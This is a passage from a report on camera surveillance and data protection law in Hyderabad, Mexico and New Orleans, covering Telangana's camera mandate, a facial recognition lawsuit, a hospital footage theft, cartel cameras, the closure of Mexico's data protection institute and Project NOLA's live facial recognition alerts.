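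The Act provides no public money, so the owner pays. Every six months, the owner must certify to the local police inspector that the equipment works. The inspector may enter at any time without notice to check. An owner who fails the check gets 15 days to comply. After that, the police can charge 5,000 rupees for the first month of default and 10,000 for the second. If the owner still hasn't complied, the inspector temporarily seals the premises, unless they are religious premises, and the licensing authority starts proceedings over the licence.

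The fees are small, and a shop owner has much more to fear from having the shop sealed. In one part of greater Hyderabad, 860 street cameras cost 7.93 million rupees, according to Telangana Today. That is about 9,200 rupees each, so two months of fees would cost less than two cameras.

The owner must hand over footage "as and when required" by the local police inspector, and the Act doesn't require the inspector to provide a warrant, a case number or a written reason. It also sets no deadline for deleting recordings and doesn't limit which staff may watch them. The government may set technical specifications for the equipment, but the Act has no rule on passwords or protection against intruders. It protects officers from lawsuits over anything they do under it in good faith.

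A legal duty to own a camera also gives the owner little reason to maintain it. Deccan Chronicle's *Police Flag Hostel Safety Lapses In Hyderabad* (2026) reports that police teams inspected 446 hostels over nine weeks. Cameras were present in 97.5% of them, but over 30% were not working. Some hostels may be too small for the Act to cover, so these figures don't measure compliance with it. Still, an owner who doesn't notice a broken camera is also unlikely to notice when a stranger gains access to a working one.

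### Cameras that residents pay for

The Act leaves out small shops, houses and most of the street, which the police cover through two schemes that rely on persuasion. In the community scheme, residents and businesses pay for cameras at junctions and in housing colonies. Telangana Today describes one project in which nine local people gave 2.5 million rupees for 77 cameras at 34 locations, or about 32,500 rupees per camera. In the other scheme, Nenu Saitham (roughly "I too" in Telugu), people put up cameras on their own property and the police record the cameras' locations.

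Telangana Today's *Hyderabad police launch new protocol to maintain city’s 24/7 CCTV surveillance* gives citywide totals from around the start of 2026. The table also includes counts for two zones in the neighbouring police district of Rachakonda. Telangana Today reported those counts separately, and they may be older.

| Area | Police-owned street cameras | Community cameras | Nenu Saitham cameras |
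|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad city | Over 16,000 | Over 50,000, including other private feeds | Over 100,000 |
| Malkajgiri zone | Not given | 5,260 | 93,061 |
| LB Nagar zone | Not given | 6,947 | 71,693 |

On these figures, the police own about one in ten of the city's roughly 166,000 listed cameras. The private share depends on whether community cameras count as private, since residents pay for them but the police choose many of the sites and watch the video. Even if they are excluded from the private share, Nenu Saitham cameras make up about 60% of the total. It is unclear how many cameras exist because of the 2013 Act, or whether the police count those separately.

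The state has bought far fewer cameras. In July 2026 Telangana's police chief, C.V. Anand, said the Safe City programme had 2,306 working cameras across the region's four police districts and was installing another 862 (Srinivas, 2026, *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance*).

The feeds go to a police command and control centre in Banjara Hills. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* puts the centre's capacity at 600,000 cameras at once, more than three times the number listed in the city. Community cameras are the most likely to be connected. Telangana Today reported that the police had linked all 250 cameras of one project in the central zone and planned to link 1,050 cameras at 212 religious sites in Malkajgiri that they considered vulnerable. A camera outside a mosque may deter an attacker, but it also gives the police a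 record of who prays there.

Police may have only mapped many of the Nenu Saitham cameras, which lets officers know whom to ask for video after a crime but not watch it from the centre. That is changing in Cyberabad, the police district on the city's western side. According to Deccan Chronicle, its commissioner has ordered stations to map every camera, connect existing ones to the police network and replace old recorders with models designed for networked cameras. This matters to passers-by because officers who must visit a shop for a recording usually have a particular crime in mind, whereas they can watch a connected camera, or search its footage with software, without one.

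### How much of the city the cameras see

For a 2021 campaign, Amnesty volunteers mapped visible outdoor cameras in two Hyderabad neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh. Researchers then estimated the area within view of each camera and concluded that cameras covered a little over half of the area surveyed in one neighbourhood and more than three-fifths in the other.

Volunteers could miss cameras behind tinted windows and count broken ones, since they can't tell from the pavement whether a camera works. Two neighbourhoods are also too few to represent a city of this size. Amnesty International's *India* (2021) nevertheless warned that Hyderabad was "on the brink of becoming a total surveillance city". The release describes the state's cameras as capable of facial recognition, but the map shows only where a camera could film somebody, not how often software compares the faces. The release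 also cites a finding by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that Telangana had more facial recognition projects than any other Indian state.

### A photograph in the street

Hyderabad's police have also collected images of faces without fixed cameras. In May 2021, during a partial Covid lockdown, officers stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, near Shahran Market. They told him to take off his mask so they could photograph him. He refused, and they photographed him anyway, according to The Wire. Jha (2023), in *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*, adds that they used a tablet. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, dates the stop to May 2019, but the mask and the lockdown make 2021 far more likely.

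Masood wrote to the police chief through a lawyer and got no answer, so he sued. He is Muslim and has worked with minority groups that the police often target. In Dawn's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*, he said he feared a false match could lead to harassment and wanted to know who could see his photograph and how they would use it. The article calls his case the first of its kind in India.

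His petition argues that no law authorises facial recognition in Telangana, that the police don't need it, that its intrusion on privacy is out of proportion to any benefit, and that nothing prevents its misuse. He can argue all this without proving that the software ever misidentified him. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT* states that the group helped to draft the petition. Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* reports that the petition also argues that benefits to policing cannot make an illegal practice legal, and that nobody has proved those benefits.

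The police answered that facial recognition deters crime and has helped them catch criminals. They also told Context that they infringe nobody's privacy because they don't enter anyone's home. In a sworn statement to the Telangana High Court, Anand, then the city's police commissioner, described the system as a standalone tool for preventing crime and identifying suspects and missing people, MediaNama (2023) reported. According to Jha, Anand called it entirely legal and denied that the police used it covertly or without consent. He said it compares the face of someone suspected of an offence, or "moving under suspicious circumstances", with a database.

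Consent is the weakest part of this answer. If Masood's account is accurate, he refused when the officers asked to take his picture, and they took it anyway. The phrase about suspicious circumstances is also broad enough to let an officer photograph almost anyone out during a lockdown.

On the main legal question, Masood can rely on a 2017 judgment in which nine Supreme Court judges held that privacy is a fundamental right. Any intrusion must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Catching criminals is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about the other two conditions. The 2013 Act lets an inspector demand video from a shop, but it doesn't mention face matching or photographing people in the street. The police would have to rely on their general powers to investigate crime, and a court could reasonably question whether those cover collecting a facial image of a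 man they don't accuse of anything.

In January 2022, the High Court asked the state to respond, and the police had done so by January 2023. No ruling is known, and it is unclear whether the case is still active.

In August 2026, Hyderabad's police commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, described mobile command vehicles that would count the people in a crowd and identify offenders by their faces (Farooq, 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*). Scanning a crowd checks many more innocent people than looking up one suspect's photograph, so false alerts are more likely.

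### The theft at the maternity hospital

The worst documented harm from private cameras in India was the theft of footage from a maternity hospital in Rajkot, in the western state of Gujarat. It did not involve face matching. In early 2025 journalists alerted Gujarat police to YouTube clips of pregnant women being examined and given injections, according to Vibes Of India's *Inside India's Largest CCTV Breach* (2025). Police in Ahmedabad registered a case on 17 February and traced the footage to Payal Maternity Home, a private hospital in Rajkot. The hospital's staff learned of the theft when a reporter called, according to Vibes Of India's *Rajkot Labour Room CCTV Hack Exposes Major Privacy And Cybersecurity Breach*.

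The thieves could steal the footage remotely. Many camera systems have an online dashboard where anyone with the password can log in and watch. Botcrawl's *Gujarat Hospital Data Breach Exposes CCTV Footage on Foreign Porn Sites*, which retells a Times of India investigation, attributes the theft to default passwords that the owners had never changed. This is a common weakness and a likely explanation, though the police may have found other ways the thieves got in.

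Rajkot was one of many targets. LatestLY, a news site that draws on the same newspaper, reports that the thieves got into at least 80 dashboards in 20 states and took nearly 50,000 clips over nine months of 2024. The cameras belonged to hospitals, schools, offices, shopping malls and private homes. Eastern Eye's *Hackers stole and sold hospital CCTV videos, Gujarat police say* gives 50,000 as the number of cameras, but LatestLY's count of clips is much more plausible. If both reports describe the same break-ins, 50,000 cameras would mean an average of about 625 per dashboard, which is hard to believe when some of the dashboards belonged to maternity homes and family houses.

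According to India Weekly, police allege that a commerce graduate from Surat broke into the hospital's system and passed the videos to a man in Delhi. The second man allegedly turned them into QR codes and sold them to people who ran YouTube and Telegram channels. Short clips on YouTube attracted buyers, and a link in the description led them to a Telegram group that charged 2,000 rupees per video, according to The Week's *Gujarat Three held for selling videos of women patients* (2025). Feminism in India's *Rajkot Hospital Footage Leaked* gives a range of 700 to 4,000 rupees, depending on what the clip showed.

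The Lokmat Times found that one Telegram channel advertised more than 90 such videos. Selling each one ten times for 2,000 rupees would bring in 1.8 million rupees, and the sellers could copy the files at no cost.

Police arrested three people within two days of opening the case and four more later. It is unclear whether any have stood trial. Telangana Today reported that officers also raided the hospital and took statements from its doctors and staff. No account mentions a fine or other penalty for the hospital. Its director told the BBC that the cameras were there to protect doctors. That may explain a camera in the corridor or at reception, but it doesn't justify one that films a woman's examination, or a recorder that strangers can access from another city.

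No patient had filed a complaint when Eastern Eye reported on the case. Some of the women may not know that they were filmed or that the video was sold. Others may recognise themselves but stay silent because a complaint would mean telling police, and perhaps family, which video shows them. It is unclear whether the hospital or the police have told any of the women.

The theft and sale of the Rajkot footage did not require AI. A camera was in a room that should not have had one, its recorder was connected to the internet with a weak password, and men were willing to pay for the footage. The partner cameras in São Paulo, which opened without a password, show that systems with advanced analytics can have the same basic security failure. Software could make a future theft worse, since a thief can now search a large archive in ordinary words, but no account of the Indian case mentions such a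 tool.

Telangana's camera law covers entrances, exits and parking areas, so it wouldn't have required a camera in the Rajkot hospital's examination room. But the policy of adding as many private cameras as possible leaves thousands of owners to secure their own recordings, and like the hospital, they may have nobody responsible for doing so.

### Security tests for new cameras

Since April 2025, India's central government has required makers of internet-connected cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories for security testing before selling new models. The rule is sensible because a hospital administrator can't inspect a camera's code, and it should keep some badly built products off the market.

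But the tests came too late for cameras already on walls, and anyone with the owner's password can still get into a tested camera. It is unclear whether break-ins have become rarer. In April 2026, a year after the rule took effect, *Labour room videos leaked online* (Kava, 2026) showed that the trade was continuing. Reporters from The News Minute, an Indian news site, bought access to the groups and found thousands of clips from labour rooms and small clinics. Some of the footage could predate the rule, so the finding is better evidence of the sellers' freedom to operate than of the quality of new cameras.

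### What the data protection law requires so far

The laboratories can't control what an owner does with the recordings. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers that, but as of December 2026 its main duties don't yet bind camera owners. The government is introducing the law in three stages under rules it issued in 2025.

| From | What takes effect | Effect on a hospital with cameras |
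|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The legal basis for the Data Protection Board | None yet |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers | None |
| 13 May 2027 | Notices, security, breach reporting, individuals' rights and penalties | Must comply, unless exempt |

A consent manager is a company that lets people give and withdraw permission in one place for many apps to use their data. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, reports that applicants need a net worth of at least 20 million rupees and must apply to the Board through a new website. The website works, but the Board still had no members to decide on applications when the site opened in mid-November. Consent managers will be of little use to people filmed by street cameras, since nobody asks for their consent.

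The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, promises that people will be able to file and follow complaints to the Board online or through a mobile app, and that a tribunal will hear appeals. Organisations will have 90 days to answer requests from people who want to see, correct or delete their data. Board members will serve two-year terms and may be reappointed, according to DPDP Wiki, a compliance company's guide, so a member who hopes for a second term will have a reason not to annoy the central government, which makes the appointments.

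Until May 2027, a woman whose video was stolen can seek compensation under the Information Technology Act of 2000 from a company that failed to protect sensitive data. She would have to bring the claim herself and identify herself as the patient in the video, which she may want to avoid. She would not have to do this if a regulator could inspect the hospital on its own initiative.

### How far the state is exempt

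Even after May 2027, the law will place few duties on the police. Anandan explains in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (2026) that section 17(1)(c) removes most duties and all individual rights when someone processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. Only the duty to keep the data secure and a basic duty of compliance remain. Nobody has to authorise the exemption or show that the processing is necessary, so the exemption would cover the face matching that Masood is challenging.

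As Anandan describes it, the exemption covers "any processing" for these purposes, so private owners might be able to use it too. The Act allows personal data to be used only with consent or for a closed list of "legitimate uses". A shop that films a pavement can't rely on consent and may struggle to find its purpose on the list, so it might argue that it films to prevent theft and is therefore exempt. A hospital could make a similar argument about cameras that protect its doctors. If a court agreed, the hospital would still have to secure its footage, but it might not have to tell patients about a breach, because breach reporting isn't among the duties that still apply to exempt processing. A court could also read the exemption more narrowly, though the Board would normally consider the question first.

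The central government may also exempt any state agency from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order. For five years, it may exempt particular organisations or classes of organisations from any provision. State bodies need not delete data after it has served its purpose. The Act also removes the public interest test for disclosing personal information from India's freedom of information law, so Masood would find it harder to learn what the police hold on him.

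In January 2026 the responsible ministry consulted large technology companies on a proposal to apply the exemptions for state agencies immediately instead of after 18 months, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian research group. It is unclear whether the ministry adopted the proposal. If it did, the exemptions would have taken effect long before the duties they cover.

The Supreme Court may narrow the exemptions before the duties take effect. In February 2026 the transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak challenged several of them, and Anandan expects the court to test them against its 2017 privacy judgment. In August the court also agreed to hear a petition from A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, against the Delhi police's use of live facial recognition and smart glasses on protesters. The petition alleges that two private companies store the data. For Masood, a ruling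 in either case could settle many of the questions the Telangana High Court has left open.

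## Mexico: criminal groups' cameras and the end of the data protection institute

Criminal groups in Mexico install their own cameras rather than breaking into other people's, as the thieves in India did. They often mount the cameras on power or telephone company poles and use them to watch soldiers, police and rival gangs.

### Cameras on utility poles

The best-described network was in Reynosa, a city in Tamaulipas across the border from Texas. According to the Associated Press's *Cartel surveillance cameras found in Mexican border city* (2015), the authorities seized 39 cameras there over two days in May 2015. The cameras drew power from overhead electric lines and connected to the internet through phone cables on the same poles. They had modems and could also work wirelessly. Motherboard reports that the parts included a video card, a data encoder and a power feeder, and that the group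 could control each camera remotely.

Several cameras pointed at an army base and others at the offices of the attorney general and other government agencies, according to Fox News' *Mexico removes 136 cartel video cameras monitoring streets in border city*. A camera outside a prosecutor's office also films anyone who goes in to report a crime. Noticieros en Línea reports that the group watched civilians as well as federal and state forces.

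The army, navy, federal police and state police took part in the removals. On 16 June they removed another 39 cameras and caught two men installing one. The total eventually reached 136, so the group either had far more cameras than the first search found or was replacing them as it lost them.

A later network in Reynosa had more than 100 cameras that sent video over Wi-Fi stolen from homes and businesses until state police disconnected them, according to Mexico News Daily's *Narcos had their own video surveillance system in Reynosa*. The owners of those connections might never have noticed, and an investigator who traced the video would have reached their addresses first.

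The equipment can be very cheap. In San Luis Río Colorado, a border town in Sonora, soldiers removed 24 devices that looked like ordinary porch cameras wrapped in duct tape, some attached to palm trees, according to ABC News' *Mexican authorities uncover 24 drug cartel surveillance cameras*. Prosecutors blamed "falcons", as cartel lookouts are commonly called in Mexico. Soldiers have also removed hidden cameras in Culiacán, the Sinaloa Cartel's home city, where the cartel's factions have been fighting each other since September 2024.

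Official counts have grown, but they don't all measure the same thing. El Universal Edomex's *Ecatepec bajo vigilancia criminal* (2025) covers three operations in Ecatepec, a large suburb of Mexico City. Mexico Daily Post's *490 illegal cameras have been removed in Tamaulipas between 2025 and 2026* (2026) counts removals across a whole state.

| Place | Cameras removed | Evidence of a criminal owner |
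|---|---|---|
| Reynosa, 2015 | 136 | State government blamed a drug cartel |
| Reynosa, later network | Over 100 | State security ministry blamed criminals |
| San Luis Río Colorado | 24 | Prosecutors blamed cartel lookouts |
| Ecatepec, spring 2025 | 97 | Most had no known owner |
| Tamaulipas, 2025 to early 2026 | 490 | None for the total; the cameras were outside the official systems |

An unauthorised camera on a pole could belong to a cartel or to neighbours afraid of burglars. Tamaulipas finds some of these cameras through calls to its emergency and anonymous tip lines, but the callers may not know who owns them. The state is drafting a surveillance law with rules for installing and operating cameras. A register like Ekurhuleni's would at least let honest owners identify themselves, though some might reasonably hesitate to put their names on a list that a cartel could obtain.

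Nobody has documented automated recognition in these criminal networks, and the published accounts describe video that somebody has to watch. At 30 cameras per person, the 136 cameras in Reynosa would have needed four or five people on each shift, which is few for an organisation that already pays lookouts to stand on street corners. The seized hardware doesn't rule out analytics, because software that reads number plates could run on a computer elsewhere. A cartel with such software could identify the unmarked cars that leave an army base each morning, but this remains hypothetical.

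### The hacker and Mexico City's own cameras

The most serious allegation about cameras in Mexico concerns a public network. It comes from *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2025), a partly redacted report by the US Justice Department's inspector general on how well the FBI protects its staff and sources from being tracked.

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's Sinaloa Cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker who offered a menu of services for breaking into phones and other devices. According to this person, the hacker watched people go in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest", including the FBI's assistant legal attaché, one of its officials there. The hacker then used the attaché's phone number to obtain the phone's location and the calls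 it made and received.

The FBI told the inspector general that the hacker also used Mexico City's camera system to follow the attaché through the city and identify the people the attaché met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources or cooperating witnesses.

The inspector general reports these statements without independently confirming them, and does not say how the hacker got into the camera system, how many people died, or whether any software recognised faces. The hacker may not have needed facial recognition, because the phone's location would have shown roughly which camera to open, and a person watching the video could then see who met the attaché. The hacker could have got in by using a stolen password, exploiting a technical flaw or bribing an employee, and each would call for a different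 defence.

### Private cameras in the police centres

An intruder in a police camera system can see more if private owners have connected their cameras to it. Mexico City's command centre, the C5, runs the city's street cameras and can also receive video from businesses and residents who link theirs. Other Mexican cities have similar arrangements. It is unclear how many private cameras are connected to these centres, or what their owners agree to about how the video is stored and searched.

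Two data protection laws apply to such a connection. The *Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Individuals* (Chamber of Deputies, 2025) covers the shop or residents' association that owns the camera. The *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados* (SCJN, 2025) covers public bodies such as the police once they hold the video.

The private-sector law places few requirements on somebody who only films. It allows tacit consent, which a person gives by not objecting after the operator has made a privacy notice available. A shop can therefore put up a sign and treat everyone who walks past as having agreed, even those who did not see it. The law exempts personal use, but not of data meant for disclosure, so a householder with a gate camera would find it harder to rely on the exemption after connecting the camera to the police.

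Sensitive data get much stronger protection. An operator must obtain express written consent, with a handwritten or electronic signature or another authentication mechanism. The law's examples of sensitive data include health, religion and political opinions but not biometric data. The list is not exhaustive, and the authority that enforces the law has since treated photographs collected for an identity system as sensitive. If it applied the same reasoning to street cameras with facial recognition, their owners would rarely be able to comply, because they would need written consent from passers-by.

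People also have the right to object to automated processing that evaluates their behaviour or reliability and significantly affects them, but only if the evaluation happens "without human intervention". A security firm could argue that this right doesn't apply if a guard clicks to confirm each alert, however briefly the guard looks at it.

Enforcing these rights can take more than six months. Someone who wants to see footage of herself must first ask the operator, who has up to 20 working days to answer. If the operator refuses, she has 15 working days to complain to the authority, which has 50 to decide and can extend that once by another 50. Together, these deadlines add up to 135 working days. A recorder that overwrites its video after 30 days would erase the footage long before then, unless the operator had saved a copy.

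### The end of the institute

Until March 2025, those complaints went to the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI). A constitutional reform of 28 November 2024 abolished it along with six other autonomous agencies, according to Mondaq's *Extinction of the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information*. The new data protection laws took effect on 21 March 2025, and the 2010 private-sector law lapsed.

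The reform that closed INAI split its two jobs. The Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance now enforces the private-sector data law. Transparency for the People, a new body inside the ministry, handles access to federal government information, according to White & Case's *Mexico enacts new data protection regime*. The reform also closed INAI's counterparts in the states. INAI's staff moved to the ministry under the new law, so some of the institute's expertise may have survived.

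The government defends the change mainly on grounds of corruption and cost. President Claudia Sheinbaum again cited corruption at the institute when she discussed a new transparency decree in August 2026 (Martínez, 2026, *INAI no era la mejor institución*). INAI's last president, Adrián Alcalá Méndez, rejected the charge the next day and said the institute had closed for administrative reasons (Mendoza, 2026, *Adrián Alcalá Méndez rechaza acusaciones de corrupción en el INAI*).

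*Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia* (Canchola, 2026) reports that the ministry puts the new transparency body's budget at 52% of INAI's and the savings at a billion pesos over two years. These figures imply that INAI cost a little over a billion pesos a year. The saving is substantial, but the figures don't show whether the new body does the same work for half the money or simply does less.

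The main objection is the loss of independence. INAI was autonomous, while the ministry reports directly to the executive, as National Law Review's *Mexico's New Personal Data Protection Law* points out. This matters much more when a company hands footage to the police too freely than when a department store loses its customers' addresses, because the official who would have to punish the company for sharing footage works for the same government that benefits from it.

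The loss also affects what people can find out about cameras. Under rules published in the official gazette, comptrollers' offices within each state's executive hear appeals over access to state and municipal information (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025). If Mexico City's government refuses to release the C5's agreements with private camera owners, the person who asked must appeal to another office of the same government.

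Early results support the critics. Civil society organisations calculate that only 2.4% of appeals have succeeded since INAI closed (Sustaita, 2026, *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada*). In Congress, internal comptrollers now decide appeals. By August 2026 they had resolved 125 without overturning one response in a citizen's favour (Vanguardia, 2026, *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos*). Weak appeals could partly explain a low success rate, but they can't easily explain zero out of 125. Courts can still step in, and one ordered the state lithium company to release information it had classified.

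### Wider access to private databases

In July 2025, four months after INAI closed, two laws gave the state more access to personal data. One added photographs and fingerprints to the CURP, the population registry code that Mexicans use for official business, and made it a national identity document. The other set up an intelligence system that lets security agencies consult public and private databases, including biometric and vehicle records.

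The government presented these laws as tools for finding Mexico's more than 100,000 missing people and for investigating organised crime. Families who have searched for a son or daughter for years have good reason to want agencies to compare records. Digital rights groups objected that the agencies could search the data of people not suspected of any crime, without a judge's approval for each search, and called this mass surveillance.

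The private-sector data law does little to keep companies' records from the authorities. Companies do not need consent to process personal data when another law provides for the processing, or when a competent authority issues a reasoned order, which need not come from a judge. A company that reads number plates could therefore give its records to an intelligence agency without the drivers' consent. It is unclear whether any agency has demanded a private camera operator's records in this way.

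Police could try to use the new identity photographs to identify anyone who passes a street camera, a fear that South Africa's national biometric database also raises. No account shows Mexican police doing this.

### What the ministry has done with its powers

The ministry has enforced the data law more actively than its critics might have expected. On 12 July 2026 it announced a fine of 42.8 million pesos, about $2.14 million, against the Mexican Football Federation over FAN ID, which registers football fans using their photographs. The fine was the ministry's first major data protection action and was larger than any INAI had issued, according to Baker McKenzie's *Mexico record USD 2.14 million fine for biometric data processing* (2026).

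The federation had not told fans that their photographs were sensitive data and had asked for consent with a tick box on a website. The ministry found that this could not prove who had agreed, according to its statement in La República's *Multan a la Federación Mexicana de Fútbol por incumplimiento* (2026). Nobody had leaked or stolen the data, and Chambers' *SABG's Approach to Data Privacy Enforcement Following the FAN ID Decision* concludes that the ministry may also punish everyday failures to follow the law. It puts the maximum fine for a serious violation involving sensitive data at about 75 million pesos.

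The ministry's record fine probably completes work that INAI began. INAI had already fined the federation 23 million pesos in December 2022 for collecting iris or retina data for facial recognition, including from children, without proving written consent. ECIJA (2025), a law firm, noted before the handover that the ministry would inherit an unresolved FAN ID case. The record fine may not stand. The federation plans to challenge it, denies that anyone has shown it misused biometric data, and alleges procedural errors, according to El Imparcial's *FMF impugnará multa de 43 millones de pesos por el Fan ID* (2026).

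The ministry told the Senate that it had imposed 118 million pesos in data protection fines on companies and individuals between October 2024 and June 2026, according to Cuarto Poder's *Sancionan a más de cuatro mil servidores públicos*. The total probably excludes the FAN ID fine, which the ministry announced after that period.

In September 2026 the ministry found, through its own monitoring, that someone was offering about 12.9 million customer records for sale on Telegram, the messaging service that sellers of the stolen Indian footage also used. The records included addresses and bank details, and the seller claimed they came from call centres. The ministry opened an investigation into who had held the data and whether they had broken the law, according to Noe (2026), in *Investigan venta de datos personales*.

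None of these cases concerns street cameras. The football ruling gives the ministry a strong argument against a shop or security firm that matches faces without written consent. The ministry can also open an inquiry without a complaint. Such a case would be harder if the firm shared its alerts with the police, because the ministry would be asking a court to penalise a company for a service that other parts of the government use.

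## New Orleans: a charity's facial recognition network and the police

In New Orleans, a charity called Project NOLA compared the faces of people on the street with its own watchlist and sent matches straight to police officers' phones. City law allowed the police to use facial recognition only through a slower process with several checks. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), New Orleans was the first American city known to have a live facial recognition network.

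### A former officer's camera network

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. The city's police were badly short of staff in the years after Hurricane Katrina, and Lagarde thought cameras could partly make up for the shortage. By 2015 the network had about 1,500 cameras. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a highly critical magazine article from August 2026, describes how Lagarde worked at that time. He listened to police radio, looked for a camera near each reported shooting or stabbing, and phoned the police command desk if he saw a suspect. A police spokesman confirmed that the desk's operators knew him and took his calls, though he had no formal relationship with the police.

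By 2025 the network had more than 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses, churches and other private property. Hosts pay at least $20 a month, the fee for the simplest cameras, and can ask for their own footage. If hosts paid at least that much for every camera, 5,000 cameras would bring in at least $1.2 million a year, but Project NOLA's finances are hard to see from outside. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, writes that private businesses provide much of the money and that most of the board members belong to Lagarde's family. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants the system shut down. A family board leaves few people inside the charity who are likely to overrule its founder, though it doesn't prove misconduct.

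Lagarde added facial recognition in 2022. About 200 cameras can match faces, mainly in the French Quarter, the Warehouse District and the central business district, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). They make up only 4% of the network but are concentrated in the areas where tourists go out at night. Project NOLA keeps recordings for 30 days, and its staff can search by name or photograph for the times a person appeared on the cameras.

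### The watchlist and the app

The watchlist held about 250 people in December 2025. When a federal, state or local agency publicly announced that it wanted someone for a felony, Lagarde or another supervisor added that person. Lagarde added others on his own initiative because they appeared to be involved in serious crime. During the NPR reporter's visit for the Michigan Public story, a computer voice announced a match on the "Tier Two Hot List". Lagarde said this meant someone recently seen with a gun and involved in gang activity.

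Matthew Wollenweber, a local security engineer who has obtained thousands of pages of police records about the network, told Stanley that the practice was looser. When an arrested person appeared to belong to a gang, he said, Project NOLA's staff looked for the person's associates on social media and added their pictures to the watchlist. If he is right, somebody could be put on the list because of a friend's arrest. On its website, Project NOLA also offers businesses an alarm when a known shoplifter or "blacklisted person" approaches, but doesn't explain how anyone gets onto the blacklist.

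Officers received the alerts through a mobile app. Lagarde told Axios that they downloaded it and signed up individually, since Project NOLA had no contract with the city. When the software found a possible match, the app showed the person's name and current location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. An officer could then go there and stop the person.

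### What the city's rules required

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, a month after The Lens revealed that the police had been using the technology despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). In July 2022, with killings back at levels last seen in the mid-2000s, the council voted four to two to reverse the ban and allow facial recognition for 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell had pushed for the change and called the technology a "force multiplying tool", almost the same phrase Lagarde uses for his cameras.

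Two weeks later the council added safeguards. The original proposal would have required a judge or magistrate to approve each request. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked, so the council removed that requirement and passed the rest unanimously, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The police had to report every quarter to the chair of the council's criminal justice committee on how often they requested searches, who the suspects were and whether an arrest followed.

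The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) sets out a procedure designed for an investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect. The search usually took place at a data-sharing centre run by the state police. The live alerts bypassed nearly all of this procedure.

| Step | Under the 2022 rules | With Project NOLA's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A specific crime and a picture of a suspect | Cameras scanned everyone who passed |
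| Request | A sworn form naming the crime and stating that other reasonable means had failed | An officer signed up once in an app |
| Approval | A supervisor approved each request and the intelligence unit checked it | Neither approved an alert before it arrived |
| Review of the match | A trained investigator compared the faces, colleagues checked the result, and a supervisor gave final approval | The software sent the possible match straight to the officer |
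| Record | The officer reported the outcome within 30 days, and the department compiled the figures | The department left the resulting arrests out of its reports to the council |

The policy also banned facial recognition "as a surveillance tool". It defined surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable people, a definition that reasonably covers live alerts.

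The police had one possible defence, that Project NOLA volunteered its tips. ASIS International notes that the ordinance makes some allowance for evidence that outsiders volunteer, and officers may act on a tip from a witness who recognises a wanted man in a bar. But the comparison to such a witness is weak when officers have signed up to receive tips continuously, and weaker when they send Project NOLA a photograph and ask it to look for someone.

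A live alert is useful only for the few minutes before the person walks away, so it can't go through the full 2022 review. ACLU of Louisiana's *Big Brother in the Big Easy* argues that live alerts and the review are incompatible. But a shorter check is possible, such as the one São Paulo's operators make before sending a patrol.

### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post published its investigation, by Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer, on 19 May 2025. They found that New Orleans police began receiving the alerts in early 2023, within months of the new safeguards. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* reports that the network's facial recognition was involved in at least 34 arrests, none of which the police disclosed to the council.

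The figure of 34 is Project NOLA's own claim on Facebook, according to eWeek. It doesn't show how many of those people were convicted, or how many the police would have caught anyway. Police made only 19 official requests to the state centre in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police*. Officers had a reason to prefer the app, because its alerts needed no form or supervisor's approval.

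According to the ACLU's summary of the Post's findings, nobody kept the alerts. Stanley writes that the police did not tell the people they arrested that facial recognition had played a part. A defence lawyer who didn't know about the match had no reason to ask how similar the faces were. Wollenweber (2025), in *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*, writes that the police claimed to have no records of using facial recognition. Project NOLA is a private organisation, so it doesn't have to answer public records requests.

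According to Newser's *New Orleans Is Peppered With Facial Recognition Cameras*, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April, about two months after the Post began asking for records and before the story appeared. She said one of her captains had told her about the problem. She told Project NOLA to keep the alerts off until she was sure the app met "all the requirements of the law and policies", Common Dreams reports. A formal review was to establish how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests followed, how often the matches were wrong and whether anyone had broken the ordinance. Its results have not become public.

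### The escaped prisoners and the case for the network

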